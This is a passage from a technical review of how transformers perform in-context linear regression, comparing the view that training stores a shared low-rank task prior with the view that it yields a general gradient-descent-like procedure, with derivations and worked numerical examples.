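# How transformers learn structure shared across tasks, and whether it explains their success on unseen tasks

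## In-context regression, linear attention and families of related tasks

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to perform a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay unchanged. It is best known from large language models, which, given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", will continue with "dog". Most of the theory concerns a much simpler problem, linear regression, because statisticians already know the best possible answer and can compare a trained network's answer with it. The network is nearly always a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which processes a sequence by repeatedly mixing its elements through an operation called attention.

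Here is a prompt of the kind these studies use, with three worked examples and a query:

(1, 0) → 2
(0, 1) → −1
(1, 1) → 1
(3, 2) → ?

The rule is twice the first number minus the second, so the answer is 4. A transformer that solves the prompt outputs something close to 4 in a single pass. The next prompt may follow a different rule, and the same parameters must handle it too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such a model as computing an estimator inside its activations, the intermediate numbers between input and output.

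A task is one rule linking inputs to outputs. In linear regression, the rule is given by a weight vector w, here (2, −1), with y = w·x plus noise of variance σ². The inputs have d entries and the prompt holds n examples. To train the network, a researcher draws a weight vector from a probability distribution called the task prior, draws random inputs, computes their labels, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error on the labels it must predict. The researcher then repeats these steps with new weight vectors, often millions of times.

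In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) introduced the experimental setup that later work followed. They drew inputs and weight vectors from a standard Gaussian in d = 20 dimensions and trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch. On new weight vectors, its error stayed close to that of least squares at every prompt length. The error was 0.02 with 20 examples, the point at which least squares reaches zero, and 0.0006 with 40. Memorization alone cannot explain this, because even the closest match among the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

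Those tasks have nothing in common beyond being linear. Real tasks usually have more. Suppose that twenty inputs describe a flat (floor area, age, distance to the station and so on) and the output is its rent. Each city has its own twenty weights, so each city is a task. Suppose further that five hidden factors fix all twenty weights, local incomes and climate perhaps among them. Then

w = U v

where U is a 20-by-5 table common to all cities and v holds the five numbers peculiar to one city. Every weight vector of the family lies in the same five-dimensional slice of the twenty-dimensional space. That slice is the shared subspace, and r = 5 is its dimension.

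The task covariance S expresses the same fact in matrix form. It is the average of wwᵀ over the task prior (for a prior centred on zero), and it shows in which directions the weight vectors vary and how strongly. In Garg and colleagues' setup, S is the identity matrix, so the weight vectors vary equally in every direction. For the flats, S has rank 5, so the weight vectors vary in five directions and not in the other fifteen.

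Researchers construct such families slightly differently. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2025), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, fix a matrix U with perpendicular columns, draw v from a standard Gaussian and multiply Uv by √(d/r), so that the weight vectors are as long on average as unstructured ones. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, give directions outside the subspace a tiny variance ε and take ε to zero at the end of the calculation.

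### Fewer examples than unknowns

Without the first two examples of the prompt above, only (1, 1) → 1 remains, and any weight vector whose entries sum to 1 fits it perfectly. The vector (2, −1) predicts 4 for the query, (0.5, 0.5) predicts 2.5, and (100, −99) predicts 102. The prompt doesn't contain the information needed to pick the right one. In general, n examples supply n equations, and when n is less than d they leave some directions of w undetermined. As Garg and colleagues point out, the best a model can then do without further knowledge is to recover the projection of w onto the space that the example inputs span. With d = 20, eight noiseless examples and Gaussian inputs, that projection accounts on average for 8/20 of the squared length of w, and the other 60 per cent becomes error.

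Ridge regression is the standard way to get some answer anyway. It picks the w that minimises

Σ (y_i − w·x_i)² + λ|w|²

so that among the candidates with a good fit, the short ones win. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, as *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) notes in setting up the same problem. On the one-example prompt a very small λ yields (0.5, 0.5), and so the prediction 2.5. The problem has become solvable, and the solution is wrong. The penalty treats all directions alike, and the true weight vector happens to be a long one.

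A prior does better if it is the right prior. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a column y. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior of covariance S centred on zero, one line gives the probability of w after the examples:

−log p(w | X, y) = |y − Xw|² / (2σ²) + ½ wᵀS⁻¹w + constant

The first term measures misfit and the second measures how improbable w was to begin with. Setting the derivative to zero gives a ridge-type estimate:

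ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²S⁻¹)⁻¹ Xᵀy

*Linear regression in the Bayesian framework* (2019) works through the general case. Ordinary ridge regression is the special case where S is a multiple of the identity, and if S is the identity itself, the penalty λ equals σ². The peak of a Gaussian is also its mean, so ŵ·x is the Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning that no other predictor has a lower average squared error for that prior and noise level.

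If S has rank r, its inverse does not exist, but the fit can run on the r coordinates instead. Substituting w = Uv turns each example into an equation for v alone, with Uᵀx_i as the input, and

ŵ = U (UᵀXᵀXU + σ²Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ UᵀXᵀy

where Λ is the covariance of v. Lu and Yu (2025), in *Transformer learns the cross-task prior and regularization for in-context learning*, call this the oracle ridge estimator, since it uses the true prior and the true noise level, which nobody has in practice. They study prompts with n below d but above r, and show that once n is comfortably larger than r the oracle's error in w scales as σ²r/n. The full dimension d has dropped out of the rate.

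Suppose that every task in the toy prompt's family is a multiple of (2, −1). The single example (1, 1) → 1 then determines the task, because only the multiple 1 fits, and the answer to the query is 4. For the flats, eight noiseless examples are more than enough to determine five unknowns, so the error falls from 60 per cent to zero. This improvement makes shared structure an attractive explanation for learning from few examples.

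It also helps to see where in the computation the structure enters. Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, write each prediction as a weighted sum of the labels in the prompt, Σ K(x, x_i) y_i, where the kernel K scores how much example i should count for the query x. Plain least squares uses

K(x, x_i) = xᵀ(XᵀX)†x_i

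with † for the pseudo-inverse, a stand-in for the inverse when none exists. The version adapted to the family passes both the query and the examples through Uᵀ first. Differences between inputs that no task of the family responds to then cease to count.

A training run uses a finite number T of distinct tasks, and if it repeats them often enough, the training prior is better described as a list of T weight vectors than as a Gaussian. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this prior is not ridge regression, as it is for a Gaussian, but an average of the listed vectors, each weighted in proportion to exp(−misfit/(2σ²)), where the misfit is the vector's summed squared error on the prompt. This predictor does very well on listed tasks but can do badly on others. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*,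 compared a trained transformer with both predictors, using d = 8 and σ² = 0.25. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) uses the same two priors, also with d = 8.

### One layer of linear attention

Most of the exact results concern a network small enough to solve on paper. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, arrange the prompt as a matrix E with one column per example and a last column for the query, whose unknown label gets a zero:

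| | example 1 | example 2 | … | example n | query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| input (d rows) | x₁ | x₂ | … | x_n | x |
| label (1 row) | y₁ | y₂ | … | y_n | 0 |

One layer of linear attention turns E into

E + (1/n) · V E · (K E)ᵀ(Q E)

Here K, Q and V are the trainable key, query and value matrices. The product (KE)ᵀ(QE) is a matrix of scores, one for every pair of columns of E. Multiplying VE by this matrix replaces each column with a sum of transformed columns, weighted by score. Linear attention omits the softmax function, which an ordinary transformer would first apply to the scores to make them positive and sum to one. The prediction ŷ is the bottom-right entry of the result, where the zero was.

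Most of the parameters never touch that entry. Only the bottom row of V matters, and only the first d columns of KᵀQ, because the query column ends in a zero. Write the bottom row of V as (p, c), with c a single number, and the relevant columns of KᵀQ as a d-by-d block B above a row m. As Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, show, the prediction is then a sum of four terms:

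- c · xᵀBᵀ · (1/n)Σ y_i x_i
- (m·x) · (1/n)Σ y_i (x_i·p)
- c · (m·x) · (1/n)Σ y_i²
- xᵀBᵀ · (1/n)Σ x_i x_iᵀ · p, with the query included in the sum

The last two can go, and a short argument shows why. Reverse the sign of w and of the noise. Every label changes sign, and so does the right answer, but the last two terms stay exactly as they were. If the task prior is symmetric about zero, they have no correlation with the right answer and can only add error. The (x_i·p) term has the same form as the leading one, with the matrix mpᵀ in place of cBᵀ, so a single matrix A can absorb both. What remains is

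ŷ = x · A · (1/n)Σ y_i x_i

with one trainable d-by-d matrix. The literature reaches this form, or something near it, by other roads. Lu and colleagues set p to zero because their tasks favour no direction, and they keep the term in the squared labels. Zhang and colleagues start training with p and m at zero and prove that both stay there. The argument from direction fails once tasks share a subspace, since some directions are then special. The argument from sign still holds.

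This formula can solve regression because y_i is roughly w·x_i, so the average (1/n)Σ y_i x_i is roughly Cw, where C is the covariance of the inputs. If A is the inverse of C, the layer outputs roughly w·x, the right answer. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) gives this intuition. On the three-example prompt, the label-weighted average is (1, 0), a poor guess at w = (2, −1). Multiplying it by the inverse covariance of those three inputs, which has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), gives exactly w.

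That example makes the method look better than it is, because the inverse came from those particular inputs. Ridge regression computes a new inverse for each prompt, whereas the layer applies the same A to every prompt. Garg and colleagues used the simplest choice, A equal to the identity, as a baseline, and it did far worse than either least squares or their full transformer. The best A for finite prompts depends on the task covariance as well as on the inputs, which is the basis for the idea of a stored prior.

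Wu, Zou and colleagues define their model by the one-matrix formula in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023). They interpret the formula as one step of gradient descent from w = 0, with A as the step size. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports an almost perfect match between such a step and a trained layer.

A full transformer has several features that this layer lacks. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so a head can output a weighted average of labels, dominated by the examples most similar to the query. This suits curved functions, where nearby points are the most useful. Depth lets a later layer work on columns that earlier layers have altered, so it can correct a first estimate using the inputs actually in the prompt. Layer normalisation rescales each vector by the spread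 of its own entries. Feed-forward layers process each column separately.

If the prior has a non-zero mean, so that all cities share a typical set of weights, the sign argument above no longer holds. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) shows that linear attention alone then has an error it cannot remove, and that a fuller block reduces it. The difficulty is that the one-matrix formula has no term to store the typical weights, so it predicts zero when the labels average out to zero.

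One-layer linear attention is linear in the labels and in the query, but it multiplies labels by inputs, so it is not linear in the prompt as a whole. The "linear transformer" of Lu and Yu stacks several attention layers with layer normalisation after each, ends in a nonlinear layer, and outputs an estimate of w instead of a prediction. They describe the resulting map as highly nonlinear in the prompt, and argue that it has to be, because a well-regularised estimate depends nonlinearly on the examples. An exact theorem about the one-matrix model does not directly apply to theirs.

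### What counts as an unseen task

Claims that transformers "generalise to unseen tasks" can mean at least three things. First, the unseen task may come from within the same family. In the flats example, this would be a new city with new weights, whose five factors are drawn from the same distribution (the task prior) as in training.

Now suppose that training covered coastal and inland cities, each kind with its own subspace of weight vectors, and that no training city mixed the two. A river port whose weight vector is the sum of a coastal one and an inland one has probability zero under the training prior, but it is a linear combination of training tasks, so it is an unseen task within their span. Kwon and colleagues study this case by training on weight vectors from two perpendicular subspaces and testing on a third that lies between them at an angle θ, which they vary from 0 to 90 degrees.

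An unseen task outside the span has a component that no combination of training tasks can produce. Takanami and colleagues test this case by drawing w from a Gaussian over all d dimensions. With d = 20 and r = 5, a quarter of w's squared length lies in the shared subspace on average.

The authors' own labels do not line up with these distinctions, or with one another:

| Work | Label in the paper | Weight vector at test time | Sense |
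|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | in-distribution generalization | one from the training list | seen |
| Takanami and colleagues | in-distribution generalization | new v, same U | unseen, within the family |
| *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* | out-of-distribution | new draw from the Gaussian behind the training list | unseen, within the family |
| Kwon and colleagues | out-of-distribution | from between the training subspaces | unseen, within the span |
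| Takanami and colleagues | out-of-distribution generalization | Gaussian over all directions | unseen, outside the span |

The senses can also overlap, because "within the family" refers to the prior, while "span" refers to the tasks used in training. With five hidden factors (r = 5) and only three training cities (T = 3), a fourth city from the same family will almost certainly have a component outside the span of the first three. The senses are clearly distinct only when T is at least r.

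The coverage of the training prior also matters. Zhang and colleagues prove that their one-layer model, given long enough prompts, still works when the task changes to an arbitrary weight vector w. But they trained it on weight vectors from all d directions, so no linear task lay outside the span of the training tasks. Their result is therefore not evidence that a model can generalize outside the subspace it trained on. The same model fails under a separate kind of novelty, a change in the distribution of the inputs, because A then inverts the wrong covariance.

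Whether shared structure explains success on unseen tasks depends, among other things, on whether the model needs it. With d or more clean examples it does not, because least squares works without shared structure. With fewer than d, the prompt does not contain enough information for accurate prediction, so the parameters have to supply the rest. It is less clear that they must supply it as a subspace, because a long enough list of memorised tasks would also narrow down the candidates.

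*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) argues that training encodes the task family and that the examples in the prompt mainly locate the new task within it. In one experiment, a transformer trained on a hidden subspace of a 21-dimensional family of quadratic functions clearly beat ridge regression on all 21 dimensions, as it would if it had stored the subspace. But the network would still have to find the new task's coordinates in that subspace from the prompt. The question is therefore whether learned shared structure is necessary for success on unseen tasks, whether it is sufficient, and for which sense of "unseen".

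## The view that the transformer stores a shared prior and applies it to new tasks

On this view, a transformer can solve a new regression problem from a handful of examples mostly because of what it learned from earlier tasks. Its parameters store what the tasks have in common, so the prompt only needs to identify the particular task. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* states this position most strongly, arguing that in-context learning "is fundamentally a form of cross-task learning" and that training does part of the statistical estimation that would otherwise depend on each prompt alone. The paper limits this claim to cases where the shared structure is low-dimensional and the examples can identify the task within it.

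This view is appealing because sharing structure across tasks leaves fewer numbers to learn. In the flats example, all cities share the table U, which has 100 entries, and each city adds five numbers of its own. A thousand cities therefore need about 5,100 numbers, compared with 20,000 if each city had its own twenty weights. Once the model has learned U in training, it has to infer only five numbers for each new city instead of twenty.

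Lu and Yu take the same view of linear regression with fewer examples than unknowns. They say training stores both a prior and a regularization strategy, which is a rule for how far to trust the prior over the examples. Ordinary ridge regression tunes its penalty afresh for every data set and carries nothing over to the next. Lu and Yu also give an explicit procedure that pools rough estimates from all the training prompts into one mean and one covariance, then uses these as the penalty for each new prompt. They claim that a transformer learns something equivalent, or better, merely by reducing its prediction error across many prompts.

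They add that a stored prior helps only up to a point. If the task family has at least as many free coordinates as the prompt has examples, even the oracle ridge estimator, which uses the true prior, does badly. A stored prior reduces how much the model has to infer from the prompt, but the prompt still needs enough examples for the model to infer the rest.

Whether a large trained transformer works this way is hard to establish. For one layer of linear attention it is a matter of calculation.

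### The best matrix for one layer

The layer predicts ŷ = x·A·g, where g = (1/n)Σ y_i x_i is the label-weighted average of the inputs. Suppose that the inputs come from N(0, I), that the task prior has mean zero and covariance S, and that the noise has variance σ². The query is independent of everything else, so the expected squared error is σ², which no predictor can avoid, plus

E|w − Ag|²

This second part is the excess error. Minimising it means finding the best linear map from g to w, which is itself a least-squares problem, with the solution

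A = E[wgᵀ] (E[ggᵀ])⁻¹

Two averages are therefore enough. Substituting y_i = w·x_i + ε_i gives

g = Ĉw + (1/n)Σ ε_i x_i

where Ĉ = (1/n)Σ x_i x_iᵀ is the covariance of the inputs that happen to be in the prompt. On average Ĉ is the identity, so E[wgᵀ] = S.

The other average takes a little more work:

E[ggᵀ] = E[ĈSĈ] + (σ²/n)I

Written out, ĈSĈ is a sum over pairs of examples, divided by n². There are n(n − 1) pairs of different examples, and each contributes S. The remaining n terms pair an example with itself, and each contributes E[xxᵀSxxᵀ], which for Gaussian inputs equals 2S + (tr S)I. Here tr S, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of S, and it equals the average squared length of w. Adding up,

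E[ggᵀ] = (1 + 1/n)S + ((tr S + σ²)/n)I

and so

A = S[(1 + 1/n)S + ((tr S + σ²)/n)I]⁻¹

with an excess error of tr S − tr(SA).

The term with the identity matrix measures how much g fluctuates because the prompt is short. tr S appears there alongside σ², even when the labels have no noise, because the other coordinates of w also affect the labels when the layer estimates one coordinate, and a plain average cannot separate their effect from noise.

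The formula is easiest to read one direction at a time. In a direction where the weight vectors have variance λ, the layer multiplies g by

nλ / ((n + 1)λ + tr S + σ²)

Components along directions in which tasks vary a lot barely change, those along directions in which tasks vary little shrink towards zero, and those along directions in which tasks never vary become zero.

The published versions match this apart from notation. In their appendix, Kwon and colleagues give A as the inverse of (1 + 1/n)I + ((tr S + σ²)/n)S⁻¹, which is the same matrix after multiplying through by S. This requires S to be invertible, so they use the tiny extra variance ε. Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, also assume a full-rank S, and their matrix is smaller by a factor of n because they sum over the examples instead of averaging. For identity-covariance inputs,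 *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* proves exactly the form above, even when S is rank-deficient, so the low-dimensional case needs no limiting argument.

Li and colleagues prove that the full layer, with its separate key, query and value matrices, cannot do better than the one-matrix formula, provided that all odd moments of the inputs, weights and noise vanish. This condition is a somewhat stronger version of the sign symmetry used earlier. They prove the same optimum for a single layer of H3, a state-space model without attention. Storing a prior in this sense is therefore not peculiar to transformers, since it lowers squared error in any architecture that can multiply labels by inputs and average the products.

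They also trained such layers, with d = 20, on tasks that favoured one common direction to varying degrees. The measured errors matched the theoretical curve. For prompts of 20 noiseless examples, the theoretical error falls from 10.2 when the tasks favour no direction to 3.5 when they favour one most strongly, with an average squared length of 20 in both cases. The plotted results are the best of 20 or more training runs, so they show that training can reach the optimum, but not how often it does.

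In this small model, the claim that the transformer stores the prior is almost literally true. Given n and σ², we can use A to solve for the λ of every direction and so recover S. Without noise, however, A determines S only up to overall scale, because doubling every weight vector leaves A unchanged.

### Five directions out of twenty

Now let the tasks share a subspace. If w = Uv, with perpendicular unit columns in U and a standard Gaussian v, then S is the projection onto that subspace. Every direction inside has variance 1, every direction outside has variance 0, and tr S = r. The formula collapses to

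A = n/(n + 1 + r + σ²) · S

The layer averages the products y_i x_i, removes the part of the average outside the subspace, and shrinks the rest by a single factor. As the prompts get longer, this factor approaches 1 and A approaches the projection onto the subspace, which is how Kwon and colleagues interpret A.

Take d = 20, r = 5 and no noise, the dimensions of the flats and of Kwon and colleagues' experiments. The weight vectors have an average squared length of 5, so always predicting zero gives an error of 5. With 20 examples in the prompt, the calculation runs as follows:

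- Using g itself as the estimate of w gives an error of 5.25, slightly worse than predicting zero. Each of the 15 directions outside the subspace contributes 0.25, and the five inside contribute 0.3 each.
- Projecting onto the subspace removes the 15 outside contributions, 3.75 in all, and leaves 1.5.
- Shrinking by 20/26 lowers the error further, to 1.15.

Most of the gain comes from identifying which directions to ignore. Shrinkage, the regularization half of Lu and Yu's account, contributes less here, but the wrong amount still increases the error. The shrinkage factor suits the prompt length used in training. A layer optimised for 200 examples uses a factor of 200/206, which is almost no shrinkage, and its error on a 20-example prompt is 1.42.

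In general, the excess error without noise is r(1 + r)/(n + 1 + r). This can be compared with the error of a layer with the same architecture, optimised for weight vectors of the same total size spread evenly over all 20 directions. That layer's matrix is a multiple of the identity, so it treats every direction alike and has the same error on the five-dimensional family as on its own tasks. Any difference between the two layers' errors on that family is therefore due to what the layers stored during training.

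| Excess error, no noise | n = 8 | n = 20 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, optimised for the five-dimensional family | 2.14 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| One layer, optimised for tasks in all 20 directions | 3.62 | 2.56 | 0.48 |
| Least squares, shortest solution that fits | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge regression with the true prior (the oracle) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predicting zero | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first two rows, the layer without the shared structure needs (1 + d)/(1 + r) times as many examples to reach any given error as the layer that has stored the subspace. Here the ratio is 3.5, so the layer that has stored the subspace does as well with 20 examples as the other does with 70. With noisy labels the ratio moves towards d/r, which is 4. This is the most exact form of the view's central claim, that a transformer needs fewer examples in the prompt when training has already settled where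 the answer can lie.

The lower rows are less flattering. The oracle reaches zero error with eight examples, and would with five, while the layer with the same subspace stored in it still has an error of 2.14. At n = 20, plain least squares, which makes no use of shared structure, beats the layer outright. (That comparison depends on perfectly clean labels. With 20 examples, 20 unknowns and any noise at all, least squares becomes wildly unstable.)

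A stored prior is not enough for learning from few examples, as the two-dimensional prompt from earlier shows. If every task is a multiple of (2, −1) and the prompt contains only (1, 1) → 1, the average g is (1, 1). Projecting it onto the line through (2, −1) gives (0.4, −0.2), which has the right direction but a fifth of the right length, so the prediction for the query (3, 2) is 0.8 when the answer is 4. The estimate is too short because the input (1, 1) is mostly perpendicular to the line. Ridge regression on the single coordinate would correct for that by dividing by the input's squared component along the line, but the layer can't, since its matrix is the same for every prompt. Learning from few examples also requires solving the small problem that remains after the prior is applied, and one layer of linear attention does that crudely.

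Storing the subspace, however, takes little room. Li and colleagues also worked out the best layer when the product of its key and query matrices has limited rank. This layer keeps the directions of greatest variance and drops the others, so a rank of five loses nothing for the flats. When they trained rank-limited layers on a covariance with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the errors again matched the formula.

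### What one layer cannot store

The prior affects the derivation only through S, and this would be true even if the weights were not Gaussian. Given the inputs, g is linear in w, so the squared error is quadratic in w and its average depends only on second moments (averages of products of two entries of w). Two priors with the same S therefore lead to the same layer, even if they differ in other ways.

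In the example of coastal and inland cities, half the cities are of each kind, and the two kinds occupy perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces. Kwon and colleagues prove that the optimal layer depends on such a mixture only through its total covariance. Here that covariance is half the projection onto all ten directions, so the layer is the same as it would be for a single Gaussian over those directions. It captures the ten directions but not the fact that each training city uses only five of them. Its error on 20 noiseless examples is 1.77, compared with 1.15 for a layer that had only one kind of city to handle. A Bayes-optimal predictor would reach zero error after six noiseless examples, because it could then rule out the wrong kind of city, whose five unknowns cannot fit all six equations.

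By the same reasoning, if a finite training list of T weight vectors has the same S as a Gaussian, the one-matrix layer is the same for both. The layer therefore cannot memorise individual tasks, even when doing so would help. It illustrates the shared-prior view clearly, but it is a poor test of that view against its rivals because its formula excludes memorisation.

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, constructed a prior whose covariance captures almost none of its important structure. Their tasks are the 256 paths down a binary tree with eight levels of branching. Each of the 255 branching points has its own coordinate, and a task's weight vector is non-zero only at the eight points along its path. The sign of each entry gives the direction the path turns next, and the entries get smaller further down the tree. The family is simple, since eight binary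 choices determine a task. Yet its covariance has full rank, so no subspace smaller than the whole space contains all the weight vectors.

Raj and Reddy limited how many numbers a model could pass from the examples to the query, and compared three designs under the same limit. A single linear-attention layer keeps the coordinates with the greatest variance, which are near the top of the tree. Because each level has twice as many branching points as the one above, k numbers cover only about log₂ k levels. A model with k layers, each passing one number, can use the sign at the root to choose a branch and then do the same at each level below, so it covers about k levels. Among the trained models, the single linear-attention layer did worst, a single layer with feed-forward blocks (the multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, of a standard transformer) did better, and the deep model with these blocks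 did best, though it fell short of the performance calculated for the path-following strategy.

They also replaced a deep model's attention keys, from an early layer onwards, with keys it had computed on a prompt for a different task. Its error rose sharply when that task was on a distant branch, but only slightly when it was a neighbouring task. This is decent evidence that the deep models follow the branches.

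All three designs did about equally well on a Gaussian prior. With Gaussian weights, the labels shift the best estimate of w but do not change how uncertain each direction remains, so a first pass over the data gives no reason to change the second. The oracle does far better than the single layer in the table above, also on a Gaussian prior, because those prompts have only 20 examples, which leaves plenty for a prompt-specific correction to fix. Raj and Reddy's theory takes the number of examples to infinity and increases the noise along with it, so Ĉ is exactly the identity and such a correction has nothing to fix.

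The layer also cannot store a non-zero average, such as the typical weights that all cities might share. The derivation still holds with S as the plain average of wwᵀ, but S now includes the typical weight vector as if it were another, very strong direction of variation. The layer then has to estimate the typical weights again from every prompt.

The resulting error can be large. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* tests a case with d = 20, 40 noiseless examples, and task weights that vary with variance 1 around a mean of 10 in every coordinate. The formula gives an excess error of about 114 for the one-matrix layer, compared with 6.9 if the mean were zero. The layer misses part of the signal the tasks share. The nonzero mean also raises tr S from 20 to 2,020, which makes the layer shrink its estimate of the weights to about 2 per cent in each of the 19 directions perpendicular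 to the mean, so it loses almost all of what distinguishes one task from another.

The paper's remedy is an MLP after the attention layer, and even a linear one will do. The combined block computes

ŷ = x·β + x·A·(1/n)Σ (y_i − β·x_i)x_i

with a trainable vector β. In effect it subtracts a standard prediction from every label, applies the one-layer method to what is left, and adds the standard prediction for the query back on. This amounts to one step of gradient descent from β instead of from zero. At the optimum β equals the prior mean, and A is the same matrix as before with S measured around that mean. The error then no longer depends on how large the typical weights are.

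For attention alone, the paper proves an extra error at least proportional to the squared size of the typical weights divided by n. This gap closes as prompts grow, so attention alone falls short only on short prompts, which are the ones that matter here. The paper also compares versions of a six-layer GPT-2, an ordinary softmax transformer, trained with and without MLP blocks. With typical weights of zero, the loss was 0.003 with the blocks and 0.024 without them. With typical weights of 10, it was 0.013 with them and 8.871 without. Removing the blocks also makes the network smaller, but this probably explains little of the increase at 10, since the loss rose so little at zero.

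These results are consistent with the shared-prior view, but they show that what a transformer can learn of the prior depends on its architecture. One layer of linear attention stores a covariance, adding an MLP lets it store a mean, and deeper networks can use structure that neither captures. Anyone who claims that a transformer "has learned the prior" should therefore state which features of the prior it has learned.

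### What should be true if the view is right

The view most directly implies that two models with the same architecture but different training can answer the same prompt differently. Suppose both receive the single example (1, 1) → 1 and the query (3, 2). A network trained on multiples of (2, −1) should answer about 4 if it is deep enough to solve for the remaining coordinate, while one trained on weight vectors from all directions should answer about 2.5. The view would be wrong if the answer depended only on the prompt. Li and colleagues' trained layers pass a version of this test, since their errors follow the covariance of the training tasks.

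If the transformer stores a shared prior, the number of examples it needs should depend on r, the dimension of the shared subspace, and hardly at all on d, the dimension of the full task space. When the tasks are noiseless and come from a shared subspace, a capable model should succeed with somewhere between r and d examples, which is too few for any method without prior knowledge. With fewer than r examples, it should fail no matter how long it was trained. A model that did well with fewer than r would have to be using knowledge narrower than the subspace, such as a list of particular tasks.

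To learn the subspace S, the model needs training tasks that span it, which takes at least r tasks. A model trained on fewer should do badly on new tasks from the family. Once there are enough tasks to identify S, adding more should help little. The view doesn't determine how many tasks are enough when prompts are short and labels are noisy. The number may well depend on d, because a five-dimensional subspace is easier to find in twenty dimensions than in a thousand.

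On this view, the subspace should be detectable inside the model. In a single layer, A would have r sizeable eigenvalues and d − r near zero. A deep network has no single matrix to inspect, so the evidence has to come from its outputs or activations. That evidence may not settle whether the network has learned the prior or only behaves as if it had.

The view also implies that a model relying on the stored projection should miss any component of a new task that lies outside the shared subspace, even when the prompt is long enough for least squares to recover that component exactly. A model that had learned a general method of regression would not miss it.

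## The view that varied training produces a general learning procedure

The main rival to the shared-prior view holds that a transformer trained on enough different regression problems learns a method of regression that works on almost any weight vector, even one unlike those in training. On this view, the parameters hold the algorithm, and everything about the particular task comes from the prompt.

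Garg and colleagues provided the first evidence. When they trained the model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, its error stayed close to that of the unrestricted model, although using the closest match on such a list would have left an error of about 0.5. They also tried prompts unlike any in training. When inputs were confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace, the error fell to 0.036 after 10 examples, the point at which least squares also succeeds. When each coordinate kept the same sign across all the examples but not in the query, the error was 0.004 after 40 examples, which rules out a lookup of similar inputs. The network handled new directions much better than new magnitudes. Tripling the weights raised the error at 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.028, and tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58.

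Akyürek and colleagues, in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, asked which procedure such a network runs. They proved that a few transformer layers can perform a step of gradient descent, or update an exact ridge regression solution with one new example. Then they trained networks on problems with d = 8 and compared the outputs with those of textbook methods. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks of two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and networks of eight or more layers matched least squares. They also trained small networks, called probes, to read intermediate quantities from the activations. The sum Σ y_i x_i became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector around layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would need them. A probe can't show that the network uses the quantities it finds,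 and they call this evidence preliminary.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

For linear attention the algorithm can be read off the weights. Start with the average squared error of a candidate w on the prompt's own examples:

R(w) = (1/2n) Σ (y_i − w·x_i)²

Its gradient is

∇R(w) = −(1/n) Σ (y_i − w·x_i) x_i

Gradient descent moves w a little way against this gradient. Preconditioned gradient descent first multiplies the gradient by a matrix A, so that some directions get longer steps than others:

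w_new = w − A∇R(w)

From a starting point of w = 0, the residuals y_i − w·x_i are just the labels. One step gives w₁ = A·(1/n)Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction x·w₁ is the one-matrix formula for a linear-attention layer. The layer gets there as follows:

1. The key and query matrices use only the input rows, so the score between example i and the query is xᵀA x_i.
2. The value matrix keeps only the label row and reverses its sign, so example i contributes −y_i.
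3. The layer multiplies contributions by scores, averages them over the examples and adds the result to the query's empty label slot, which goes from 0 to −w₁·x. Reversing the sign gives the prediction.
4. The layer does the same to every example column, so the label y_j becomes y_j − w₁·x_j, the part of the label that w₁ fails to explain.

The last step allows layers to be stacked. The second layer receives residuals in place of the labels, so it computes the gradient at w₁ and takes another step from there. The three-example prompt from the beginning, (1, 0) → 2, (0, 1) → −1 and (1, 1) → 1, shows this with A equal to the identity in every layer. The first layer reaches w₁ = (1, 0) and predicts 3 for the query (3, 2), where the answer is 4. The second reaches (4/3, −1/3) and predicts 3.33, and the third predicts 3.56. Each further layer removes a third of the remaining error, so the error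 is below 0.03 after ten layers.

Von Oswald and colleagues devised this construction in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* and then checked whether training produces it. Besides the match in predictions, they found that averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones, after correcting for scale, did not reduce accuracy. When they ran the trained layer several times in a row, with some damping, the error kept falling just as it does under repeated gradient descent. The repeated runs are better evidence than matching outputs, because the layer ran only once per input during training.

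Deeper linear networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them by adding one operation per layer to gradient descent, which replaces each input x_i with (I − γXᵀX)x_i. The operation shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. In the toy prompt, the inputs vary three times as much in one direction as in the other. Applying the operation once with a well-chosen γ reduces that ratio to about 1.1, and gradient descent then converges much faster.

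Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that training has a reason to find the gradient step. For noiseless tasks from a standard Gaussian, the lowest possible training error for one linear-attention layer belongs to a single preconditioned step. In a direction where the inputs have variance c, the step size is

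n / ((n + 1)c + total input variance)

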